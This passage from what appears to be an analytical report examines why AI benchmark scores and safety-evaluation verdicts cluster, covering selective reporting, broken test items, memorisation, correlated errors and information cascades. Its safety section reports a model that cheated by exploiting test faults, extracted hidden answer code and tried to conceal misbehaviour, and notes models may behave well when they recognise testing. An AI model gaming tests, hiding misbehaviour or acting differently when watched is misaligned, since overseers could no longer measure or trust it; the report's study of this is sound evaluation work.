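Withholding low scores would narrow the spread much as publishing the best of several runs does. If many evaluators each ran the example model once, and those who got less than 78.3% published nothing, the published scores would be 1.1 points too high on average. Their standard deviation would be 0.8 points, as small as for the best of ten runs.

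To measure whether selection narrows the spread of AI results, researchers would need both the scores that several evaluators published for one model and the scores they discarded. No published study appears to have compared the two.

### Fresh data

Developers can avoid the inflation by using one set of data to choose a setup and reporting its score on another. Biau proves that this works in his model, as long as the second set plays no part in the choice. For example, a developer could choose the best of ten equally good prompts, run it once more and publish only the new score. The example model would then score 78.3% on average, with the ordinary standard deviation of 1.4 points.

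A rerun on the same questions removes the effect of lucky answers, but not the advantage of a prompt that happens to suit those questions. To remove that advantage, the developer needs new questions. The developer could split the existing ones, but on a small test this makes the score less precise. If the developer chose a prompt on 99 questions and reported the score on the other 99, the standard error for questions in general would rise from 2.9 points to 4.1. The second set also has to stay out of the search for a prompt, because a developer who sees a disappointing score on it, changes the prompt and tries again is selecting on that set too.

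Chatbot Arena can get fresh data more easily because users keep voting. Under the policy LMArena (2025) published in September, developers may still test several private versions. If they release one, its score counts as preliminary until it has enough new votes. This should remove most of the inflation due to luck if LMArena relies mainly on the new votes. If it combines them with an equal number of old votes, about half of the inflation will remain.

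### A record of every attempt

Fresh data doesn't show how many versions a developer tried or which one a score belongs to. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every private result permanently and limit how many versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. The best score from three equally good versions is 0.85 standard errors too high on average, compared with 2.0 for the best of 27. Under the September policy, LMArena still shares the results of private tests only with the developer.

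Kostiuk and Enevoldsen recommend publishing the range of a model's scores across many prompts, or at least a measure of how sensitive the model is to the prompt. Readers could then see whether the headline score was typical. Biau likewise recommends recording the analysis a study selected and, if possible, all the others the researchers considered.

A complete record also lets readers correct a score that has already been selected. Biau's correction subtracts the expected inflation, which depends on how closely related the attempts were. A developer who says only that 81% was the best of ten attempts hasn't given readers enough information to apply it. The correction is 2.1 points if the ten were separate runs of the example model, but 1.5 points if they were related ways of scoring one run, with a correlation of 0.5.

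## Why do rival models bunch at the top of leaderboards?

Each model has its own true score, so close scores on a leaderboard may mean that the models are about equally good or that the test can't distinguish them. Selective reporting can push the scores closer together, but much of the bunching would remain without it.

### How close the leaders are

The best models have drawn closer in Chatbot Arena's user votes. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI's top model led Google's by 205 points in early 2023. The top four models spanned about 97 points in the previous year's index and only 22 points in March 2026, from 1,503 for Anthropic to 1,481 for OpenAI. Arena's ratings resemble the Elo scale from chess, on which a model should win 76% of votes against a rival it leads by 205 points, 64% with a 97-point lead, and 53% with a 22-point lead.

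Although some gaps between models have closed, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) grew from 7 points in August 2024 to 49 in March 2026.

Arena ratings have no maximum, so a score ceiling can't explain why the leaders bunch together there. But users may mostly ask questions that every leading model answers well, which would have a similar effect.

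### Running out of marks

A fixed test has a maximum score, and wrong answers in the key lower it. Suppose a 500-question test has wrong answers in its key for 15 questions (3%), and each new model makes half as many mistakes on the other 485 as the one before.

| Sound questions answered correctly (%) | Published score (%) | Lead over the previous model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 77.6 | |
| 90 | 87.3 | 9.7 |
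| 95 | 92.2 | 4.9 |
| 97.5 | 94.6 | 2.4 |
| 98.75 | 95.8 | 1.2 |

A model that always gave the true answer would score exactly 97%. Ten such models from ten companies would get the same score without any company copying another.

The standard error also shrinks as scores rise, from 2.2 points at 50% to 0.8 at 97%, but the leads shrink faster. In the table, the better model makes half as many real mistakes whether it leads by 9.7 points or 1.2, but the first lead is more than six standard errors and the second is little more than one.

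Wrong answer keys can also change the ranking, because a weaker model may pick the keyed answer by mistake while a stronger one is marked wrong for the correct answer. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a scoring rule that accepted "$5" but rejected "5 dollars". In another example, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place after researchers corrected a benchmark. The researchers looked for questions that unusually many models got wrong, and 84% of those they flagged across nine benchmarks had real faults.

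It is less clear how common such faults are. Stanford HAI's index reports rates of invalid questions from 2% to 42% on nine benchmarks. But its chart labels these figures "Precision@50", which normally means the share of real faults among the 50 questions that a detection method ranks as most likely to be faulty. If the label has that meaning here, the full benchmarks probably contain a much lower share of invalid questions.

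### Two audits of coding tests

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Many of the tests required details that were missing from the task description, such as a particular function name. If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best score at the time.

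Later models exceeded that ceiling. Anthropic reported a score of 96.0% for Claude Opus 5, or 20 failures, so the model must have passed at least 62 of the 82 faulty tasks. A model can pass a faulty task by guessing the unstated requirement or by remembering the official fix. OpenAI found signs of memorization in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. When OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, each of the three reproduced at least one official fix in close detail.

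OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and another by software engineers found 249. Yet the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, well above the roughly 70% a model would get by solving all the sound tasks and none of the broken ones.

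Rival models bunch at the top partly because some broken tasks are too easy. Their tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers classed 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks this way, which leaves about a quarter broken in other ways. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post about a separate audit, puts unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Some models also copied fixes from the projects' histories, the loophole that Datacurve found. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test for that reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

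In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task for either benchmark. Outsiders therefore can't check how many broken tasks a given model passed.

### Questions that leak into training

When rival models have memorised the same questions, their scores move closer together. Two models that would score 60% and 80% without memorisation score 80% and 90% if both memorise half the answers, which halves the gap. If only the weaker model memorises half the answers, they tie at 80%.

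*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) shows how much test-set leakage can raise scores. Researchers deliberately trained versions of BART, a small, older language model, on public test sets. One version scored 92.0% on MMLU, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading model on the public leaderboard, scored 80.9%.

Accidental leakage is harder to measure. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study of two programming tests, which found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the questions most and least similar to their training data. Familiar questions may also be easier, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap. He also notes that developers now mention memorisation in footnotes to their own scores. In its footnote for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports that its checks flagged some problems in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

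### Similar training and shared mistakes

Rival models may score alike even without leaked questions, because developers train them on much of the same public text and use similar methods. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made in forecasting the answers to 568 questions. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

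In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a four-option question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after allowing for those factors.

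Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that also allows for accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is how often two models give the same answer, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is how often they would if each kept its accuracy but they answered independently. Two models that each score 80% on four-option questions should agree 65% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 85% of the time, *κ* is 0.57. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

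Faulty answer keys could produce part of this trend. On a test where 3% of questions have wrong keys, a model that gets 70% of the other questions right will have about 9% of its apparent mistakes caused by wrong keys. For a model that gets 97% right, wrong keys cause about half. Two strong models will usually both give the correct answer to a question with a wrong key, and this counts as a shared mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro that all 37 models tested got wrong, sometimes with the same answer, which makes those questions natural places to look for errors in the key.

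More recent evidence suggests that shared mistakes depend on more than who built the model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers on RewardBench. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as between different versions of Gemini. The average correlation between leading and open-weight models was 0.07. The difference between leading and open-weight judges was less consistent on a second test, on safety.

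Models' scores are closer together when the models fail on the same questions. Whether they also choose the same wrong option makes no difference, because all wrong answers are scored the same. Suppose two equally good models average 80% on tests of 500 questions. If their mistakes are independent, exactly one will be right on 32% of the questions, and the difference between their scores will have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If exactly one is right on only 10% of the questions, the standard deviation falls to 1.4 points.

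### One ability behind many tests

Models that bunch on one benchmark often bunch on others, because the tests measure overlapping abilities. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks (15 elsewhere in its notes) rank the models they have in common. The median correlation between two rankings was 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order. It was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Close scores on five benchmarks are therefore much weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

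Epoch warns that some of these benchmarks cover models released years apart, which almost any test would rank in the same order. The correlation may be lower among models released within a few months of each other, which are the ones competing for first place.

Models with close averages can also have different strengths. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared the top 20 models on each of ten leaderboards, or all the models if there were fewer than 20. For each pair, he checked whether the model with the better average had a meaningful lead, won on more than 60% of the tasks, and would keep its lead if he removed up to a fifth of the tasks. In more than half the comparisons, it failed at least one of these tests. On MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten models, and including more subjects didn't reduce the failures.

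### Releasing a model when it catches up

Developers can also create bunching by choosing when to release a model. Suppose a model in training gains one point a week on a prominent benchmark, and the company releases it as soon as a weekly test puts it above its rival's 80%. Its score will be between 80% and 81%. That score may be accurate, since the model really is about level with its rival. Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens, because developers rarely publish scores for the versions they hold back.

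SWE-bench Verified has the kind of cluster this would produce. Of the nine developer-reported scores compared earlier with Vals AI's, five lie between 80.2% and 80.9%, but Vals AI's own scores for those five models range from 68.8% to 78.8%.

If every developer had averaged five runs, and answer noise made up half the variance, five identical models would still span about 1.3 points on average. The span of 0.7 points is rather small by comparison, but these five models attract attention because their scores are close. The other four models in the same comparison had developer-reported scores of 87.6% or more.

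The scores may cluster because the companies improved their scaffolds until the faulty tasks limited further gains, because they released their models once they reached 80%, or because they adjusted their evaluations until their scores matched their rivals'. Only the last would be herding, and the scores alone can't show which of these happened.

### The same models on a harder test

A harder test can show whether models with similar scores are really close in ability or the first test was just too easy to separate them. Three of the models near the top of SWE-bench Verified were also tested on the harder FrontierBench.

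| Model | SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI (%) | FrontierBench, Harbor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6 | 21.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0 | 33.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0 | 43.3 |

Percentage scores compress differences between models near the top of the scale. The gap between the best and worst of the three models grows from 8.4 points on SWE-bench Verified to 22.2 on FrontierBench, the harder test. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 5 has 32 successes for every failure and Opus 4.8 has about 8, so their odds of success differ by a ratio of roughly four to one. On FrontierBench, the ratio is about three to one, so the models are no further apart by this measure.

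All three models come from Anthropic, and rivals can remain close on harder tests. Harbor's score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierBench was 34.4%, 0.6 points above Fable 5. In Anthropic's runs, the gap was 3.8 points. FrontierBench has 74 tasks, so the standard error is more than five points when its scores are used to estimate performance on technical tasks in general. Neither result can establish which model is better or that they are equal.

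### Similar models and repeated use of a test

Developers who keep choosing models by their scores on the same test will gradually select for luck on those questions. Similarity between models reduces this effect, because a new model that is nearly the same as the others is less likely to outscore them by luck.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) used this idea in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* to explain why rankings on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, remained valid after years of reuse. They compared 66 models and found that a typical pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, when independent mistakes would have produced 62%. For equally good models, that much overlap would reduce the expected inflation of the best score by about a third.

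Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 images and still be 95% confident that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. The usual method, which ignores similarity between models, gives 257,397. Allowing for similarity raises the number about fourfold. This guarantee applies when researchers choose the models before seeing any results, but Mania and colleagues showed that similarity can also help when researchers choose models after seeing some results.

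Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) later tested the danger more directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 small models and chose their settings either on the test itself or on separate data. On CIFAR-10, another image test, using the test gained nothing in 48% of runs, almost always because both methods chose the same settings. On MRPC, a language test, this happened in only 13% of runs. For 20 of the 24 combinations of model and test in the main results, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Rankings barely changed when developers tuned every model the same way, but tuning only some models on the test would give them an unfair advantage.

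Benchmarks may also stay reliable under repeated use because developers respond only to clear improvements on the best score so far. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) finds that this protection can be weaker when a leaderboard publishes separate scores for many tasks. With several tasks, a model can set a new best in many different ways, so each submission can reveal more about the hidden questions. In the worst case, the number of questions needed for reliable results grows with the square root of the number of submissions instead of its logarithm.

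Allouah and Duchi attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of systems that randomly chose between two models for each question, then using the feedback to build a final system. When the leaderboard revealed only new records for the average score, this final system came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials. When the leaderboard revealed the task scores of every system that no earlier one had beaten on every task, the figure rose to 95%. These deliberate attacks used up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

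## What does agreement between safety evaluations rest on?

Anyone with an account can run a coding benchmark on a released model. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour often requires access or information that only the developer can provide, so fewer outsiders do it. For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave the research non-profit METR (2026) a special "railfree" version of the model, access to its raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

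Safety results are also harder to interpret than benchmark scores. The worst failures may be rare, another AI model often grades the answers, and the published conclusion may be only that the risk is low. Evaluators can therefore easily agree without having learned much.

### No failures in 50 trials

Suppose ten evaluators each try 50 times to make a model help with a cyberattack, and the model refuses every time. The evaluators agree perfectly, but the model might still help once in every 500 attempts. At that failure rate, the chance that all 500 trials pass is:

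$$(1-0.002)^{500} \approx 0.37$$

Perfect agreement is therefore quite likely for a model that would fail 2,000 times in a million such requests. The null model predicts almost no spread when failures are this rare, so the agreement isn't a sign of herding either.

An evaluator who sees no failures in *n* independent trials can exclude, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

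For 50 trials, this limit is 5.8%. Pooling all 500 trials lowers it to 0.6%, but only if the evaluators used different prompts. If all ten used the same 50 prompts, and the model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, nine of them repeated the first one's test and the limit is still 5.8%.

The difference matters more for a model with a higher failure rate. If the model fails on 2% of all suitable prompts, ten evaluators who each used 50 different prompts would all see no failures about one time in 24,000. If they all used the same 50 prompts, they would all see no failures 36% of the time.

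The prompts should also test for different kinds of failure. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw no rogue behaviour when it simply gave Claude Mythos Preview a task, but that when AISI placed the model partway through an act of sabotage, the model continued twice as often as its predecessors.

Even varied prompts won't expose failures if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves well for that reason. Every evaluator would then find no failures, and more trials wouldn't correct this shared error. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

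### The same verdict from different measurements

A verdict such as "low risk" hides most of the disagreement between the measurements behind it. Suppose five independent evaluators each measure a dangerous ability in a model and call the model low-risk if the result is below a fixed threshold. The table shows how often all five would call it low-risk.

| True value's distance below the threshold (standard errors) | Chance that one evaluator says "low risk" | Chance that all five do |
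|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3% |
| 1 | 84% | 42% |
| 2 | 98% | 89% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99% |

In every row, the highest and lowest of the five measurements would differ by 2.3 standard errors on average. When the model is well below the threshold, all five will usually fall below it despite that spread.

In its report on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors, but its measurement of the model's abilities was very uncertain. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its best estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350. Another evaluator could have got half or twice the best estimate and still been within METR's range.

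For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended mainly on how METR treated cheating. The model exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
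| Count it as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard those attempts | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | over 270 | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that, by this rule, GPT-5.6 is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If two evaluators both published 11 hours for GPT-5.6, they might agree only because both had followed METR's rule.

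METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. Its reliance on those scores means the conclusion is not wholly independent of OpenAI's own testing, though it may well be right.

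### Three successes in ten attempts

Safety tests that take a long time to run often have few trials, which makes both agreement and disagreement hard to interpret. AISI's The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint of the same model.

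The success rate doubled, but the difference could easily be luck. If both checkpoints had the same underlying success rate, Fisher's exact test shows that a difference at least this large would occur about 37% of the time. AISI would have needed about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%. The newer checkpoint may still be better, since it also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one never completed it.

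GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier Mythos checkpoint. But a result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with any true success rate between about 7% and 65%, so the match is little evidence that the two models are equally capable.

### How much settings change a safety score

Safety benchmarks with hundreds of questions have less of this problem, but their scores can depend heavily on the evaluator's settings. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three small open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, on five public benchmarks: TruthfulQA for truthfulness, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs for social bias, ToxiGen for implicit hate speech, and XSTest for refusal of harmless requests.

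The study varied the prompt, the randomness of the answers, the number of worked examples and the scoring method. One scoring method uses the model's written answer, and the other compares the probabilities the model gives to the available options. This produced 612 scores, 48 for each model on each benchmark except CrowS-Pairs, which allowed only 12 per model.

For each model and benchmark, Li and colleagues divided the gap between the highest and lowest scores across settings by the average score. The result averaged 54% and was largest for Qwen on TruthfulQA, where scores ran from 14.0% to 69.3%. Because this measure uses the range rather than the standard deviation, it depends on the two most extreme settings and tends to grow as researchers try more settings.

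The settings also changed the ranking of the three models on every benchmark:

| Benchmark | Rankings that occurred, out of six possible | Largest share of settings that reversed the usual order of two models |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 5 | 48% |
| BBQ | 4 | 44% |
| ToxiGen | 5 | 35% |
| XSTest | 6 | 29% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3 | 25% |

An evaluator could therefore have put the models in any order on XSTest without using an obviously unreasonable setting. Such reversals are less surprising when models have similar scores, and on BBQ the models' average scores were within 3.3 points of one another. Some reversals come from switching the scoring method. On TruthfulQA, all 12 settings that compared probabilities gave the same ranking, while up to 36% of the settings that scored written answers reversed a pair.

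Pass/fail verdicts can hide this variation completely. With a pass mark of 50%, every model passed ToxiGen and XSTest under every setting, although each model's scores varied by 35 to 43 points. On TruthfulQA, where scores were nearer the pass mark, Mistral passed under only 24 of the 48 settings.

Li and colleagues also ran Qwen on TruthfulQA in three popular evaluation packages with nominally the same settings. It scored 46.0% in lm-evaluation-harness, 61.7% in HELM and 67.7% in Inspect, which AISI developed. The task differs slightly between packages. For example, lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of whole answers, while Inspect compares the letters A to D. The packages may also have drawn different questions, so Li and colleagues offer this comparison only as an illustration.

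Their other results have limits too. They compressed the models to run on consumer hardware, used one sample of fewer than 300 questions from each benchmark, and chose the settings by hand instead of sampling the ones evaluators use. They didn't test closed models or attempts to break a model's safeguards.

Scores may vary less for larger models on some tests. In a smaller experiment with four settings, the range on XSTest fell from 34.6 points for the small Qwen model to 6.8 for a larger one, and from 13.9 to 2.0 for Yi. But on TruthfulQA, the range grew with model size for both Qwen and Yi.

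Bugs can change scores as much as settings can. An audit of the researchers' own earlier code found eight errors, one of which cut off the question in long prompts. Fixing them changed one score by 51 points. If a faulty score had matched a published one, the evaluator could have anchored on the published score and left the error in place.

### If published safety scores agreed more closely

These results give a rough idea of how far apart safety scores should be if evaluators chose their settings independently. Excluding CrowS-Pairs, the average range in *SafetyRepro* was 41 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, that range across 48 settings would imply a standard deviation of about 9 points, and two evaluators who picked settings at random would differ by about 10 points on average. The actual scores include some unusually low ones, so this is only an approximation.

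Suppose five evaluators published scores for one of these models and all five were within 2 points of one another. They almost certainly would not have chosen their settings at random, but they could have agreed without herding if they all used the same package with its default settings, just as many pollsters independently weighted by past vote. Their agreement would then be genuine, but we would learn little from it about how the model scores under other reasonable settings.

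Close agreement would be harder to explain if the evaluators had used different prompts and scoring methods. Even then, it might not be a sign of herding for a larger model, since a spread of 2 points would be normal for the larger Yi model on XSTest.

### Two companies test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, which provided a rare comparison between evaluators. Both reported results for the same six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic.

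Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on several broad points. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, reported that none of the models was "egregiously misaligned", though all behaved worryingly in some simulated situations. They found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more willing than o3 to help with harmful requests. OpenAI (2025) likewise found those two models easier to *jailbreak* (trick into giving forbidden answers). The companies used different tests, so a flaw in one set of questions couldn't have produced both results. This makes their agreement more informative than agreement between two runs of one benchmark.

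Comparisons between o3 and the Claude models depended more on the test. In Anthropic's main method, an AI agent invented scenarios and held long conversations with each model, and o3 behaved as well as the Claude models or better. When Anthropic used a second agent that favoured short exchanges, o3's advantage disappeared. In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models did slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user contradicted them, but worse at resisting jailbreaks.

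The conditions weren't equal either, and both companies warned against precise comparisons. OpenAI's testers found the contradictory prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models, then used them on Claude, which may have been vulnerable to different ones. Anthropic's text format for software tools suited Claude, but GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with it in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic also switched off Claude's extended reasoning in its main tests, while OpenAI usually left it on.

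### When an AI model marks the answers

The exercise also showed that grading errors can make one model look weaker than another. OpenAI tested jailbreaks with 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in roughly 20 ways, and an automatic grader scored the answers. The Claude models appeared slightly weaker than o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read many of the answers and concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors. The grader often missed refusals in which a model politely redirected the user, and this happened more with Claude.

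Grading errors are more serious when failures are rare. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 0.2% of the time, and the grader catches every one but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. The measured failure rate would be about 1.2%, six times the true rate. Evaluators who used this grader and ran enough trials would all get about 1.2%, even if each had written its own prompts.

Anthropic used Claude Opus 4 to score most of its conversations, including those with Claude models. To limit favouritism, Anthropic hid the name of the model being scored, although models occasionally gave their own names in the conversation. Hiding names wouldn't stop Claude from giving higher scores to answers that resemble its own. Using another company's model as the judge might not fully solve the problem, since leading models tend to make some of the same mistakes when judging.

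### Shared methods at national institutes

National AI institutes have begun to share methods as well as results. In May 2026, the UK and Australian institutes agreed to work together on best practices in evaluation and to share research findings. The following month, the UK institute announced that, in addition to Inspect, it was releasing parts of the software it uses for its own evaluations.

Sharing software should make results easier to compare. If two institutes use the same harness and still disagree, they can rule out many differences in settings and check the questions or the model version. But two institutes that both ran Qwen on TruthfulQA in Inspect would probably both get about 68%, and would have no reason to suspect that lm-evaluation-harness would give 46%.

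### Developers who review outside reports

A developer can also influence what outsiders publish. METR discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information.

This power could make published verdicts agree more closely than the evaluators do. Suppose seven of ten evaluators judge a model to be low-risk and three don't. If the developer blocks two of the three dissenting reports because they contradict the other seven, readers see one dissent among eight reports instead of three among ten.

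There is no evidence that OpenAI did this. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the report for confidential information but would not have approval over its conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review, and it remained free to publish anything that relied only on public information. The report also contains unwelcome findings, including that the model often cheated and tried to conceal misbehaviour.

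But METR also acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Any effect of this right on METR's verdict is conjecture. Readers can't settle the question from published reports, because a blocked report would not be among them.

### Reading earlier verdicts

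Evaluators also see one another's results. Anthropic and OpenAI exchanged theirs before publication to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings. AISI compares its estimates with METR's. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and calculated from METR's data that the doubling time for software tasks was 4.2 months.

The two trends agree because AISI and METR tested many of the same leading models, so both trends depend on when companies released those models. AISI also reports that its estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out. Nothing suggests that AISI adjusted its estimate to match METR's.

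Evaluators could still herd without any dishonesty if they used earlier verdicts to interpret their own results. Suppose a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and each evaluator's test gives the right answer 80% of the time. Each evaluator publishes whichever verdict seems more likely given its own test and the earlier verdicts, and trusts its own test in a tie. The first two evaluators find low risk, but the third one's test indicates danger. For the third evaluator, the odds that the model is dangerous are:

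$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8}{0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} = \frac{1}{4}$$

The model is therefore only 20% likely to be dangerous, and the third evaluator reports low risk. Every later evaluator reasons the same way and also reports low risk, whatever its own test shows. Economists call this an *information cascade*. If the model is dangerous, five evaluators who ignored one another would all miss the danger once in 3,125 times, compared with once in 25 times in a cascade.

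The consequences of being wrong alone could strengthen this effect. An evaluator who raises a false alarm might lose credibility or access to the developer's next model. But one who misses a real danger could suffer far more, and one who finds a danger that others missed could gain a reputation for it. No evaluator appears to have said publicly that it softened a verdict for these reasons, so this remains conjecture.

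Evaluators can prevent a cascade by publishing their own test results separately from their overall judgement. METR did something close to this for GPT-5.6 Sol when it gave all three time horizons and explained that its verdict also relied on other evidence. In the example, the third evaluator could report that its test indicated danger but that it still considered the model probably safe. The fourth evaluator would then know about that result, and if its own test also indicated danger, the odds of the model being safe would be even.

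## Which tests detect results that agree too closely?

A test for herding estimates how often independent evaluators would publish results at least as close together as the ones observed. Statisticians mostly use such tests to look for results that disagree too much, but the same calculations can also detect results that agree too closely.

### Q and its lower tail

The standard measure is *Q*, which adds up the squared differences between the scores and their average, each measured in standard errors. For *K* evaluators with scores *x* and standard errors *s*:

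$$Q = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{(x_k-\bar{x})^2}{s_k^2}$$

The average *x̄* gives more weight to scores with smaller standard errors. If the scores are independent, follow bell curves and have correct standard errors, *Q* follows a *chi-square distribution* with *K* − 1 degrees of freedom, so it averages *K* − 1. A *Q* far above *K* − 1 indicates overdispersion, and a *Q* far below it, in the lower tail of the distribution, indicates underdispersion. *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (Ronald Fisher, 1925) described this way of testing a set of values against their expected variance.

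Suppose four evaluators publish 79%, 80%, 80% and 81%. The squared differences from the average are 1, 0, 0 and 1. If each evaluator drew their own 198 questions, the standard error is 2.8 points and *Q* is 2/2.8², or 0.25. The expected value is 3, and independent evaluators would get a *Q* as low as 0.25 about 3% of the time. If they all ran the same questions once and the standard error is 1.4 points, *Q* is 1.0, and a value this low occurs about 20% of the time.

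Biau uses *Q* to compare studies that search for their highest result with studies that choose an analysis in advance. When the search covers a continuous range of analyses in every direction, the variance between studies falls to about half of what the chi-square distribution assumes. But *Q* can also be low because the studies' standard errors are too large.

An analyst who doesn't know the standard errors can estimate them from repeated runs. If each evaluator publishes *m* run scores and their average, the variance between evaluators should match the variance between one evaluator's runs, divided by *m*:

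$$F = \frac{m\sum_k (x_k-\bar{x})^2/(K-1)}{s^2_{\text{run}}}$$

Here *s*²<sub>run</sub> is the variance between runs, averaged over the evaluators. Biau shows that for normally distributed data, this ratio follows an *F* distribution with *K* − 1 and *K*(*m* − 1) degrees of freedom. With ten evaluators and eight runs each, it should be about 1, and it would fall below 0.36 about 5% of the time. This version needs only the score of each run, but it works only if all the evaluators used the same questions. If they drew different ones, the differences between questions would add to the variance between evaluators but not to the variance between each evaluator's runs, and the ratio would be too high to reveal herding.

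### Mendel's peas

The first famous accusation based on the lower tail concerned Gregor Mendel, who worked out the basic laws of inheritance by crossing garden peas. His theory predicted that certain crosses would produce three round seeds for every wrinkled one. In one experiment he counted 5,474 round and 1,850 wrinkled seeds; an exact 3:1 ratio would have given 5,493 and 1,831. The difference of 19 seeds is about half a standard error, which is unremarkable by itself.

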